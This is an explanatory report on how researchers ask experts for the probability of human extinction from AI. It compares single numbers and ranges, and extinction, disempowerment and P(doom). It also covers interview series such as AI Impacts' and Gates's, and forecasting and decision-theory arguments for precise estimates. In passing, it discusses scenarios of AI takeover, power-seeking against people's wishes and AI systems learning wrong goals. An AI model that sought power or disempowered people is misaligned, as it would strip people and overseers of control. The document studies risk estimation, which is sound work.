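# Asking experts for the probability of human extinction from AI: interviews, single numbers and ranges

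## What it means to ask an expert for the probability of extinction

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting a person to state a judgement, often as a probability, on a question that data alone cannot settle. Researchers have applied it to the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction, mostly through written surveys and sometimes through interviews. The research group AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, has also interviewed researchers who work on reducing AI risk. *Interviews on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* includes a typical interview question: "What's your probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100?"

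People answer this question in three ways. Some give a point estimate, which is a probability stated as one number. In AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous professor who works on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at a major AI laboratory said 25%. Others give a range, with a lower and an upper bound. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, answered 1–10% in AI Impacts' *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*. Still others decline to give a number, or they describe the risk only in words. According to Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. One reader may take "meaningful" to mean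 2% and another 30%.

### A degree of belief about an event that happens once

An expert's probability of extinction is a degree of belief, a measure of how strongly the expert expects it. It is not based on a count of past cases, and because AI will cause human extinction once or never, it cannot be the share of trials in which the event occurs, as it can for a dice throw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* explains that philosophers and cognitive scientists model states of opinion this way. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* illustrates the idea with a coin that somebody has tossed and covered with a hand. Because the coin has already landed, "heads with probability 50%" describes the speaker's ignorance rather than the coin, and it means that the speaker would bet on heads at odds of 1 to 1. A probability *p* corresponds to odds of *p*/(1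 − *p*), so 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9.

On this reading, a person can give a number and also admit ignorance. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, did both in September 2026. He told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. These remarks are consistent if the 10% is how strongly he expects the event, though they would conflict if it were a measured frequency.

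Bets are the traditional way to check a stated probability, because a person who must stake money has a reason to give the odds she believes. But a bet on an event that nobody can verify cannot reveal a probability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability*. Extinction partly fits this description, because people could verify only that it had not happened. If humanity is alive in 2101, those who bet against extinction by 2100 collect, but those who bet on it can never collect, so the stake they would offer shows little about what they believe.

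A second check is calibration. A person is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events to which she gives 10% happen, and likewise at every other level. The anonymous professor cited his own good calibration over much of his life as one reason to trust his conclusions about AI. Such a record can show that someone handles probabilities sensibly, but it comes from other questions, and there is no series of AI-caused extinctions on which to test whether the skill carries over. Critics also question calibration as a measure of good judgement in general. Suppose half the events on a list happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated, while a colleague who gives 90% to each event that happens and 10% to each that does not is badly calibrated, even though his forecast is closer to the truth every time.

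Scoring rules avoid that defect. A scoring rule is a formula for grading a stated probability once the outcome is known, and it is proper if honest reporting gives the best expected score. The Brier score, a widely used proper rule, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes 10% and reports 10% expects a score of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If she reports 1% instead, her expected score worsens to about 0.098, and if she reports 30%, it worsens to 0.13.

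This incentive fails for extinction, because forecasts can be graded only if somebody survives to grade them. In every such future, the Brier score is the square of the stated probability, so a forecast of 0% gets the best score. Survival would also be weak evidence about who had judged well. A person who says 1% expects survival with probability 99%, and a person who says 10% expects it with probability 90%, so surviving to 2101 would favour the first over the second by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

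### Extinction, disempowerment and P(doom)

Extinction means that no humans remain, while disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, which people may survive. The same person can give the two very different probabilities. The professor who gave 25% for extinction by 2100 gave 85% for permanent disempowerment by the same date, so he must have put at least 60% on AI disempowering people without wiping them out.

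The best-known surveys of AI researchers combine the two events in one question. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts put the same general question to researchers in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on a Hungarian business news site, says that the event is wider than extinction and that the figures are judgements about an unprecedented risk. Headlines are often less precise. Nobody can recover an extinction figure from the merged answer. The professor would have had to reply with at least 85%, and a reader who took this for his probability of extinction would have overstated it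 by a factor of more than three.

Looser terms make matters worse. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves discusses four broad approaches to defining "existential catastrophe", the first of which is extinction. "P(doom)", meaning "the probability of doom", began as shorthand among people who discuss AI risk online and has no agreed definition. Isaac King (2024) complains in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that it covers many claims with very different probabilities, so people who compare their figures misunderstand each other. In an informal online poll, *quick polls on agi doom*, about 80% of 21 respondents did not consider disempowerment to be doom. The sample is too small and narrow to represent experts, but it shows disagreement even within a small community that uses the word daily. The professor's P(doom) is 25% if disempowerment doesn't count as doom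 and at least 85% if it does.

King points out another ambiguity, which a better definition of doom would not remove. A person may report the probability her own reasoning leads to, or the one she holds after taking into account that other informed people disagree with her. An interviewer who wants one of these has to specify which one.

### Event, deadline and condition

A probability of extinction is incomplete without a deadline. Victoria Krakovna, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, gave around 10% for extinction over the next 15 years, according to AI Impacts' *Interview with Victoria Krakovna on the strength of the evidence*, although the standard question in the series was about 2100. Her probability for 2100 must be at least as high, since anything that happens within 15 years also happens by then, but it could be higher. If she thinks that almost all the danger is in the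 next 15 years, her figure for 2100 is still about 10%. If she thinks that each later 15-year period would carry the same risk, the probability over 75 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

Press coverage tends to omit the deadline from these estimates. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%. It set this beside Hinton's 10–20% for extinction, with no date attached, and a 25% chance from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly". Hubinger gave only a lower bound, and Amodei's outcome need not be extinction. The three probabilities answer different questions, so they can't be used to rank the men by pessimism, although the article treats them as the same warning, which they may well be in spirit. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom)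 estimates, grouped by epistemic position* cautions against comparing such figures directly because their conditions, time horizons and definitions all vary.

The condition is the part that speakers most often leave out. An expert may or may not be assuming that safety research continues, that governments regulate, or that anyone builds the dangerous systems at all. Suppose she thinks extinction is 2% likely if safety efforts continue and 20% likely if they stop, and thinks it 75% likely that they continue. Her overall probability is 0.75 × 2% + 0.25 × 20% = 6.5%. If the question states no condition, she could honestly answer 2%, 6.5% or 20%. One commenter on King's essay objected that a P(doom) figure with no stated condition sounds like a constant of nature, when it depends heavily on what people do about the risk.

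A few recent studies state the condition in the question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged the probability of catastrophic outcomes from each of 24 risks. The organisers defined the event with examples (more than one million deaths, or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses) and specified the deadline (2025 to 2030) and the condition (business as usual). The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a probability above 10%. That 10% is not comparable to Hinton's 10%, because a loss of 100 billion dollars is far from the end of humanity. Readers can see this difference because the question states its terms.

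Adding a condition to an old question makes the new answers hard to compare with the old ones. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the organisers reused the 2023 survey question but added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the surveyed researchers. The organisers list the added word among the likely reasons for the gap, along with a self-selected audience, answer boxes instead of free numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI. With so many differences, nobody can tell how much of the gap the word produced.

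### Ranges for quantities and ranges for probabilities

Even after the event, the deadline and the condition are fixed, a reply such as "1–10%" has no settled meaning. It looks misleadingly like the ranges experts give for other unknowns.

An expert can give a range for an unknown quantity, such as the number of years until machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents in how many years the probability of this would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Analysts fit a curve to each respondent's answers to show how the probability builds up over time, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) discusses the choices involved. Any percentile range can then be read from the curve. A 5th-to-95th percentile range of 2030 to 2090 means that the expert puts 5% on an earlier date, 90% on the years between,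 and 5% on a later date or on it never happening. The range is a statement about the world, so it can be checked against the date the machines arrive. An arrival in 2045 would fall inside the range, while one in 2095 would fall outside it. If the expert is well calibrated, about nine in ten of many such ranges should contain the true value.

Hilton's range of 1% to 10% is a statement about the probability of extinction by 2100. Extinction will either happen by then or not, and neither outcome would fall inside or outside the range. The range therefore can't turn out right or wrong the way a range of years can, which can be checked against the year the event happens.

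A range such as 3% to 7% has to express something beyond uncertainty about whether or when AI will cause extinction, because a single probability already accounts for both. Suppose an expert puts 4% on AI causing extinction before 2050, 3% on its doing so between 2050 and 2100, 2% on some later date and 91% on never. She is unsure of both the outcome and the date, but her probability of extinction by 2100 is exactly 7%. An expert who gives a range may, for example, be unable to choose between 3% and 7%, have a different figure for each of several assumptions, or want to convey only a rough order of magnitude. The two bounds look the same in all these cases, so an interviewer who wants to know which one applies has to ask.

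### Where researchers disagree

An interviewer who hears "1–10%" can press for one number, on the view that a person who has a belief can say how strong it is. She can record the range, on the view that a single figure would claim more precision than the expert has. Or she can leave the probability out and spend the time on the expert's reasons. The choice depends on three disputed points: what is lost when somebody turns ranges into single numbers, how far answers change with the wording and the response format, and whether interviews yield better judgements than written surveys. The third point concerns mode, the channel through which researchers collect judgements (in person, by call, by online form or by post). A single interview can mix modes. The anonymous professor, for example, gave his 25% and 85% in writing after the conversation. Most of the controlled evidence on elicitation comes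 from fields other than AI, so how much it counts here depends on who took part and what they had to judge.

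## What interview studies have asked AI researchers, and how they reported the answers

### Kruel's questions by email, 2011–2013

Alexander Kruel, a member of the online forum LessWrong, interviewed AI researchers by email. He wrote to people he called noted experts, told them who had already taken part, and asked permission to publish their answers. Gyrodiot (2020), in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, dates the series to 2011–2013 and reproduces the email. *Kruel AI Interviews* (AI Impacts, 2014) reports that he interviewed 37 experts in areas related to AI. Of the 27 that AI Impacts classified, ten worked on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), 13 were other AI researchers, one was a futurist, and three fitted none of these groups.

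Kruel asked for the probability of "human extinction as a result of badly done AI", in roughly those words. He defined badly done AI as AGI that can modify itself and that nobody can prove to be safe, and wrote the question as P(human extinction | badly done AI). The vertical bar means "given that", so the experts had to assume that somebody builds such a system. An expert who answers 20% on this assumption, but sees only a 10% chance that anyone ever builds the system, puts the probability of extinction by this route at 2%. The version AI Impacts quotes has no deadline. Kruel's latest version adds "within 100 years", which could be counted from the day he asked or from the day the system exists.

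AI Impacts published what it calls an arbitrary selection of the replies, in shortened form. Some gave a number or a bound. Peter Gacs wrote "near 1%" and Tim Finin ".001", which is 0.1% if he meant a probability between 0 and 1. Brandon Rohrer gave only an upper bound, "<1%". Pat Hayes answered "Zero" and called the whole idea ludicrous. Others replied in prose. J. Storrs Hall found extinction unlikely but conceivable, and thought it would come from a doomsday device that some military had probably built. Pei Wang didn't think it made much sense to talk about probability here.

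A few of the researchers who replied in prose answered a different question. Kruel had asked Kevin Korb to assume that the AI would be badly done, but Korb wrote that people have every prospect of building an AI that behaves reasonably towards them, which is a reason to doubt that assumption. Michael Dyer gave a probability of 100%, but for the loss of human dominance. His only comment on extinction was that people would escape it if their robot masters decided to keep some of them around.

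AI Impacts gives no average for this mixture of answers and concludes only that most respondents apparently found extinction implausible. The answers about when human-level AI would arrive were easier to summarize, because Kruel had asked for the years by which its probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Even so, only 20 of the 37 respondents gave all three years.

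### Rohin Shah's 90% and the event it described

Unlike email replies, interview transcripts can show how a person reached a number. In 2019 AI Impacts interviewed Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson about reasons to expect that advanced AI will be safe "by default", that is, without special efforts to make it so (Bergal, 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). Asya Bergal and Robert Long, who did most of the interviewing, picked prominent researchers who were relatively optimistic, so the interviews can't show how common optimism was.

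AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* is a lightly edited transcript from August 2019, when Shah was a doctoral student in AI safety at the University of California, Berkeley. Bergal told him at the start that the team hadn't really planned how to run these talks. Shah explained why he expected things to turn out fine before Bergal asked for his credence, or degree of belief, "that by default things go well, without additional intervention by us doing safety research". He said that it felt like "80 to 90%, 90%, maybe". He then objected that 90% sounded far too confident for someone who can't predict the future, but said that it still felt more like 90%. Bergal told him that was fine and asked how much this belief depended on the reasons he had given.

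Shah gave a range and narrowed it himself within a few seconds, without being pressed. Nobody asked why he had said 80%, but Bergal's follow-up drew out much of his reasoning for the 90%. His main reason was that AI would improve gradually, which would give people time to notice and fix problems. If AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week, he would put "doom" at 70% or perhaps more, though he had even less confidence in that figure than in most of his others. He later explained that he had been imagining that the AI safety field vanished while its past work and the conscientious researchers elsewhere in AI remained. His "by default" scenario therefore still included plenty of people who would correct failures.

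AI Impacts reported Rohin Shah's 90% estimate in two ways, each describing a different event from the one in the interview question. Bergal had asked Shah about things going well. In the summary above the transcript, Shah gives an extremely rough 90% chance, before taking other researchers' opinions into account, that "advanced AI systems will not cause human extinction by adversarially optimizing against humans". Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, wrote of a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention.

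A reader objected to this in the discussion under Bergal's post. If the 90% held for every version, Shah would put 10% on a bad outcome of any kind and also 10% on extinction by AI systems working against people. That would leave no probability for other bad outcomes, such as a future in which AI corrupts human values or permanently locks them in. Shah replied that he had been talking only about AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, and that he had asked AI Impacts to add a note saying so. He had assumed the interviewers had the same risk in mind, and hadn't expected anyone to publish the conversation.

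Even after this explanation, it was unclear which event Shah's estimate referred to. In an exchange of several long comments, he agreed that a conflict between AI systems and people could end in a catastrophe that people survive, and he said its probability had to be at most 10% to fit his earlier estimate. On that reading, his 10% covers more than extinction, although extinction is the only outcome in AI Impacts' summary.

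Shah also said that at another time of day, or if the question had been worded slightly differently, he might have answered 80% or 95%, but he doubted he would have said 70% or 99%. That range describes how his answer might vary between occasions, while the "80 to 90%" in the interview was hesitation over a single answer. He also expected to agree more with the philosopher Will MacAskill, whose number was very different from his, than with a random safety researcher who said 90%.

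Bergal had described the 90% figure as unusually large. When another reader asked for evidence, she said this was her impression from conversations, largely with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worry about AI risk. Although unusually optimistic for that group, the figure would have been among the more pessimistic replies to Kruel if the questions had been the same.

### Overlapping timelines in Gates's interviews

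In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, including people with no known view on the risk. Gates selected 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, and chose the other five on outside recommendations. Researchers who agree to an interview may still differ from those who decline. Most of the 97 had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment, so many were probably forming their opinions as they spoke. The project's overview, *Interviews*, reports counts of the themes in the transcripts. The researchers agreed to share 83 of the transcripts in anonymised form.

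About 75% of participants said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI. Of this group, 32% expected it in 0–50 years, 40% in 50–200 years and 18% in more than 200 years, while 28% were quite uncertain and gave a very wide range. The shares add up to 118% because several people endorsed more than one timeline during the conversation.

Suppose a researcher says early in an interview that AGI could be 40 years away and half an hour later that it might take 150. An analyst who labels each remark will count her in both the 0–50 and the 50–200 year groups. If she instead says "anywhere from 40 to 300 years" in a single remark, the analyst may count her only as uncertain. The percentages add up to 118%, so between 6% and 18% of the researchers received more than one label. The share is 18% if each of them received two labels and 6% if each received all four.

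This way of counting shows that people voiced several views, which a single forced answer would have hidden, but it loses the ranges themselves. Some of the 32% who expected AGI within 50 years also endorsed later dates. Some of the remaining 68% may have thought an early arrival quite possible, because a very wide range can start within 50 years. Probability ranges would have the same problem. If analysts sorted answers into "below 5%" and "5% or more", an expert who said 1–10% would belong in both groups or in neither.

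The main findings from Gates's interviews include no probability of extinction. Participants were split on whether the arguments for AI risk are valid, and 11 said without being asked that AGI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks. Some counts reflect what Gates chose to ask. To avoid frustrating participants who rejected the arguments, Gates was less likely to ask them about working on alignment, and only 55 people were asked that question or responded to it.

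The interviews also changed some participants' beliefs. When Gates's project followed up five to six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect. If an interview includes arguments for the risk, a probability given at the end may differ from one given at the start, so a report needs to make clear which one it contains.

### Best guesses in McLean's interviews

Euan McLean, a communications specialist at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, did ask for a probability. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) describes 17 semi-structured interviews, held from March 2023 to February 2024, in which he used a standard list of questions but could depart from it. He looked for AI safety experts with varied opinions and backgrounds, preferred senior people, and took those he could easily track down. Everyone he approached accepted to some degree that AI is an existential risk. Nobody was available from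 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its pessimism about AI, so the highest estimates in the field are probably missing.

McLean first asked whether AI could bring about an existential catastrophe and how this would most likely happen. He then asked for a single number: "What's your best guess at the probability of such a catastrophe?" For the arrival date of human-level AI, which can later be checked against events, he instead asked for a range, as a 60% or 90% confidence interval.

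McLean also asked people to reason from their own picture of the world rather than defer to others, which settles the ambiguity that King complained about. The event whose probability they were estimating was less clear. Most respondents took "existential catastrophe" in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Some people could survive such a catastrophe. Other respondents talked about an AI takeover or permanent damage to society. McLean acknowledges that people often answered subtly different questions and that he changed the wording as the project went on.

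Only some of the 17 interviewees discussed the probability with McLean. Many of them had little confidence in their estimates, and many complained that the question was unhelpful. McLean collected the estimates in a chart and gave a few probabilities in his text, with their context. The researcher Nora Belrose gave about 1% to an AI takeover and about 5% to extreme inequality that becomes permanent. Neither figure is a probability of extinction, and a reader who saw only the 1% would miss the outcome that worried her more. David Krueger gave a 60–80% chance that people will build human-level AI primarily from deep learning, the technique behind today's systems. McLean printed that range without reducing it to a single number.

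For a chart of how many major breakthroughs still separate today's AI from human-level AI, McLean asked some respondents directly and inferred the predictions of others from "the vibe of the conversation". He is open about this and jokes about how scientific it was, but readers of the chart can't tell which predictions he inferred. When he reports how many respondents held a view, he also warns that the rest did not necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every interview.

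### AI Impacts' series on the strength of the evidence

The interview series that AI Impacts began publishing in 2023, conducted by Rose Hadshar, comes closest to this report's topic. AI Impacts lists four core questions, which asked interviewees to introduce themselves and their work, give their probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, name the evidence they found most convincing for existential risk from AI, and sum up the overall state of the evidence. The question about convincing evidence took up most of the time. Follow-up questions were meant to cover misalignment and power-seeking.

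The list puts the number before the reasons, the reverse of the order in Shah's interview. It also pairs a probability of extinction with evidence about existential risk, which is a broader category. An expert may therefore give a probability that everyone dies and then describe evidence for a loss of control. In that case, the best-documented part of the interview supports a different claim from the one the expert gave a probability for.

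AI Impacts approached researchers its team knew or knew of at prominent laboratories, AI safety organisations and universities. It describes this selection as unsystematic and expects substantial bias from the choice of people and from who agreed to talk. Everyone interviewed was already concerned about AI risk and spent at least some of their working time on reducing it. They therefore know the evidence well, but they also have an incentive to read it as stronger than it is. AI Impacts recommends treating the interviews as a source of evidence for AI risk claims rather than as an unbiased review. The probabilities are likewise weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. In July 2024 the team was still waiting for permission to publish further summaries, so readers could see only the answers cleared for publication.

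According to AI Impacts, Jacob Hilton, who answered 1–10%, thinks the case that AI systems will become very powerful is strong, but that the evidence for misalignment is much more uncertain. He also attributes only around half of existential risk from AI to misalignment, with misuse by people among the other causes. His answer is not directly comparable to Shah's 10%, which excludes deliberate use of AI to cause harm, because Hilton was asked about extinction from AI by any route. If he had counted only the routes Shah counted, his bounds might have been about half as high.

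AI Impacts reports that Victoria Krakovna's central concern is AI systems that seek power against people's wishes. It is unclear from the summary why her 10% covers 15 years rather than the period to 2100. The interviewer may have worded the question differently, or Krakovna may have chosen a period over which she felt able to judge. If she chose it, that suggests she expects the danger soon or distrusts longer forecasts.

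She also said that her view of AI risk is based roughly 60% on conceptual arguments and 40% on relevant examples from experience. These percentages describe how much each kind of reason contributes to her view, but a reader skimming her summary could mistake them for estimates of risk.

The anonymous professor's summary is the most fully documented of the three, with quotations and time stamps. He had said that machines would need to get somewhat better at planning before they seriously marginalised most people. When Hadshar asked how confident he was that they would improve this much, he said 95%. She then asked why he would be surprised if they didn't. He answered that more computing power had already solved many related problems, and that he expected computing power to grow by a factor of a hundred or a thousand within a few years. He said that growth alone would make him 80% confident,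 even without better algorithms. Her follow-up question thus separated his 95% into 80% based on computing power and a further 15 points based on other progress.

He sent his figures of 25% for extinction and 85% for disempowerment in writing. They have no such breakdown, and AI Impacts does not quote his wording. His comments in the conversation may partly explain why the two figures are so far apart. He saw two stable outcomes in the long run, either runaway competition that ends in extinction or a permanent totalitarian order that protects a fixed set of values. People could survive under the totalitarian order.

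The conversation also leaves unclear what he meant by extinction. He thought our descendants would become alien to us even without AI, only more slowly, and that with AI they would probably be something we wouldn't at first count as human. Some readers would call the gradual replacement of biological people by such beings extinction, while others would call it change, so the 25% may or may not include that future.

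He also agreed with critics that the evidence for AI risk is weaker and more speculative than what governments normally require for expensive policies, but he kept his high estimates. A survey that collected only the 25% and the 85% would not have recorded his separate judgement of the evidence.

### What is missing about the ranges

To interpret a range, a reader needs to know whether the interviewer asked about it and what the expert replied. The transcript of Shah's interview shows that after he said "80 to 90%", Bergal moved on to his reasons without asking about the range. Few of the other records include this information. McLean writes that he often had to push people for a concrete story of catastrophe, but he doesn't mention pushing anyone for a narrower probability or explain why Krueger's answer ran from 60% to 80%. Gates's categories group together everyone who gave a very wide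 range of dates, regardless of its endpoints or the reasons for it. In the 2023 series, none of the four core questions is about what a range means, and the follow-ups that AI Impacts lists are about AI systems, not the number.

Hilton thinks that more training data of the right kind could easily correct the cases in which today's AI systems learn the wrong goal. He expects this to work to some extent in future systems too, but sees reasons why it might not be enough. His range of 1–10% could therefore span two scenarios, with 1% if such corrections keep working and 10% if they stop. Or he may have meant only that the risk is more than negligible and less than likely. An interviewer could find out which he meant by asking what would have to be true for the answer to be 1%. If he had the two scenarios in mind, he would describe a world in which the corrections work, and otherwise he would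 have nothing specific to describe.

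## The case for pressing the interviewee to a single number

### Choices, comparisons and scores

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options with uncertain results, would not settle for an answer like Jacob Hilton's 1–10%. A government might be considering a safety measure that would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth, and think it worth the cost only if it removes at least 0.3 percentage points of risk. The measure would remove 0.1 points if the probability is 1%, which is too little, and a full point if it is 10%, which is more than enough. The government must adopt or reject the measure, so it has to act as if the probability were either above or below 3%. If the expert doesn't say which, someone who knows less will make that judgement, perhaps without noticing.

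*Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984) reprints an essay in which Ronald Howard of Stanford University applies similar reasoning to a person's own death. He imagines someone being offered money to take a "black pill" that kills painlessly with a probability the person himself assigns. Howard's example is $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death. If the person finds that payment just acceptable, and his price rises in proportion to the risk, he should ask for $100 at 1 in 100,000 and $10,000 at 1 in 1,000. If he can say only that the risk lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, he doesn't know whether to accept $1,000.

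Readers can compare a single number with any threshold for action, but they can't use a range to decide when the threshold falls inside it. Sometimes a range is enough. A government that would adopt the measure at any probability above 0.5% can act on Hilton's range. But an interviewer rarely knows which decisions her readers will face, so she can't count on a range being enough for them.

Forecasters, who make predictions and score them afterwards, also want numbers because vague words can be misread. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance of success at about 30%, but they told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". He took this to mean that the odds were favourable. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) opens with this story. It supports using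 numbers instead of vague words, but those numbers could be ranges, since "20–40%" would have corrected Kennedy's impression just as well as "30%".

Sceptics object that a unique event has no probability to state. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, note the counter-argument that every event is unique in some way, depending on the class of events people compare it with. Next year's election, for example, has never happened before, yet people forecast elections with some success. The counter-argument is weaker for extinction. Forecasters can compare an election with earlier ones, but the closest comparisons for human extinction, such as the extinction of other species, differ from it in disputed ways.

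### What rounding cost in geopolitical forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities carry information. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments run by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. Each year the project named the best 2% of its participants "superforecasters".

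The researchers rounded every forecast to a coarser scale and measured how much its Brier score worsened. On a scale of three equal bins, similar to "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, a forecast of 90% becomes 83.3%, the middle of the top bin. This raises the squared error from 0.01 to about 0.028 if the event happens, and lowers it from 0.81 to about 0.69 if it doesn't. Rounding can therefore help people who are overconfident, so the researchers could not assume it would do harm. They averaged each group's scores on each question, because people had often forecast the same question more than once.

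The table gives the average worsening of the Brier score, with the median in brackets.

| Forecasters | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

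The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their original scores were so good (0.093 on average, against 0.153 for everyone). But every group lost accuracy on the coarsest scales.

For extinction, the results for small probabilities matter most. With seven equal bins, every forecast from 0% to 14% becomes about 7%, so Hilton's 1% and his 10% would become the same answer. Within this lowest bin, rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores by 85.8% on average and 32.2% at the median. For all forecasters together, it worsened scores by 3.4% on average but improved them by 0.5% at the median. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, rounding improved the overall scores by 1.1% on average and 7.5% at the median. Fine distinctions between small probabilities therefore improved the superforecasters' scores, but slightly worsened the whole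 group's scores on a typical question. To apply this finding to an AI researcher, an interviewer would need a record of the researcher's scored forecasts to tell which group the researcher resembles.

In the accepted manuscript of the study, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) also estimate how many equal bins forecasters could use before further precision stopped bringing a measurable gain. The average was 6.1 bins per question, and 11.3 for the average superforecaster. With eleven bins, each is about nine percentage points wide, as wide as Hilton's whole range. But percentage points are a poor measure near zero. The odds at 10% are 11 times the odds at 1%, while the odds at 59% are only 1.4 times those at 50%. *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* describes an alternative that avoids this problem by converting forecasts to log odds, then altering them by increasing amounts until the score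 becomes significantly worse.

Some experts say that they are not numbers people. In the tournament, education and numeracy barely predicted how many bins a person could use, once the researchers had controlled for forecasting skill. People randomly assigned an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning could use about 0.65 more bins. This suggests that an interviewer can reasonably ask such experts for a number, and that a little practice beforehand may help.

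The study provides only limited evidence about forecasts of extinction. Participants made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say that their data cannot show whether the results hold for forecasts several years ahead. They also did not compare single numbers with ranges that forecasters had chosen themselves. A person who says "3–7%" has decided where to put the range, so the answer gives a reader more information than a fixed bin of 0–14%. The results are therefore a good reason to let experts answer on a fine scale, but a much weaker reason to press someone who says 3–7% for a single number such as 5%.

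### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argues for the stronger claim that a rational person's degrees of belief are single numbers, however poor her evidence. Suppose someone offers her two bets on a claim H, one right after the other, and she knows both are coming. With Bet A, she loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. With Bet B, she wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both would earn her $5 whether or not H is true, so Elga thinks it would be irrational to refuse both.

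A person with a single probability *p* for H never refuses both bets. The expected value of bet A is 15(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 60%. Bet B has a positive expected value whenever *p* is above 40%. Every probability is below 60% or above 40%, so at least one of the bets always has a positive expected value.

Now suppose her belief is a range from 10% to 80%. At 10%, she expects to gain $12.50 on bet A and lose $7.50 on bet B. At 80%, she expects to lose $5 on bet A and gain $10 on bet B. Neither bet is clearly good or bad, so a permissive rule lets her refuse each one as it comes, and she may miss the certain $5 she would get by taking both.

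The same problem arises for a range of 1–10% with different stakes. Suppose bet A loses $95 if H is true and wins $6 if it is false, while bet B wins $100 if H is true and loses $5 if it is false. Taking both bets gains $5 if H is true and $1 if it is false. Bet A is attractive if the probability of H is below about 5.9%, and bet B if it is above about 4.8%, so a person with a single number again takes at least one bet, while a person with the range may take neither. H has to be an ordinary event because nobody could collect on extinction.

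A defender of ranges can say that the woman should treat the two bets as a package and accept bet B if she has refused bet A. Elga replies that once bet A is gone, bet B is the same bet it would have been if nobody had offered bet A. If she cares only about money, the earlier refusal shouldn't matter. Philosophers still dispute this reply, since people often have good reason to stick to a plan. She could also choose by one fixed number inside her range, but then she would make all her choices by that number, and the rest of the range seems to serve no purpose.

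If Elga is right, an interviewee who can honestly offer only "1–10%" falls short of a standard of rationality. Even so, she may not already have a single number in mind. She may have to form one during the interview, so how the interviewer helps her do so matters a great deal.

### The encoding interview

*Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) describes how the Decision Analysis Group at Stanford Research Institute turned experts' judgements into probabilities. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) explains the group's interview in detail. The interview has five phases (motivating, structuring, conditioning, encoding and verifying) and usually lasts 30 to 90 minutes. In about half of cases, the phases before encoding take longer than encoding. Most of the manual's examples concern quantities such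 as a product's yearly sales, so an interviewer has to adapt each phase to a single event like extinction.

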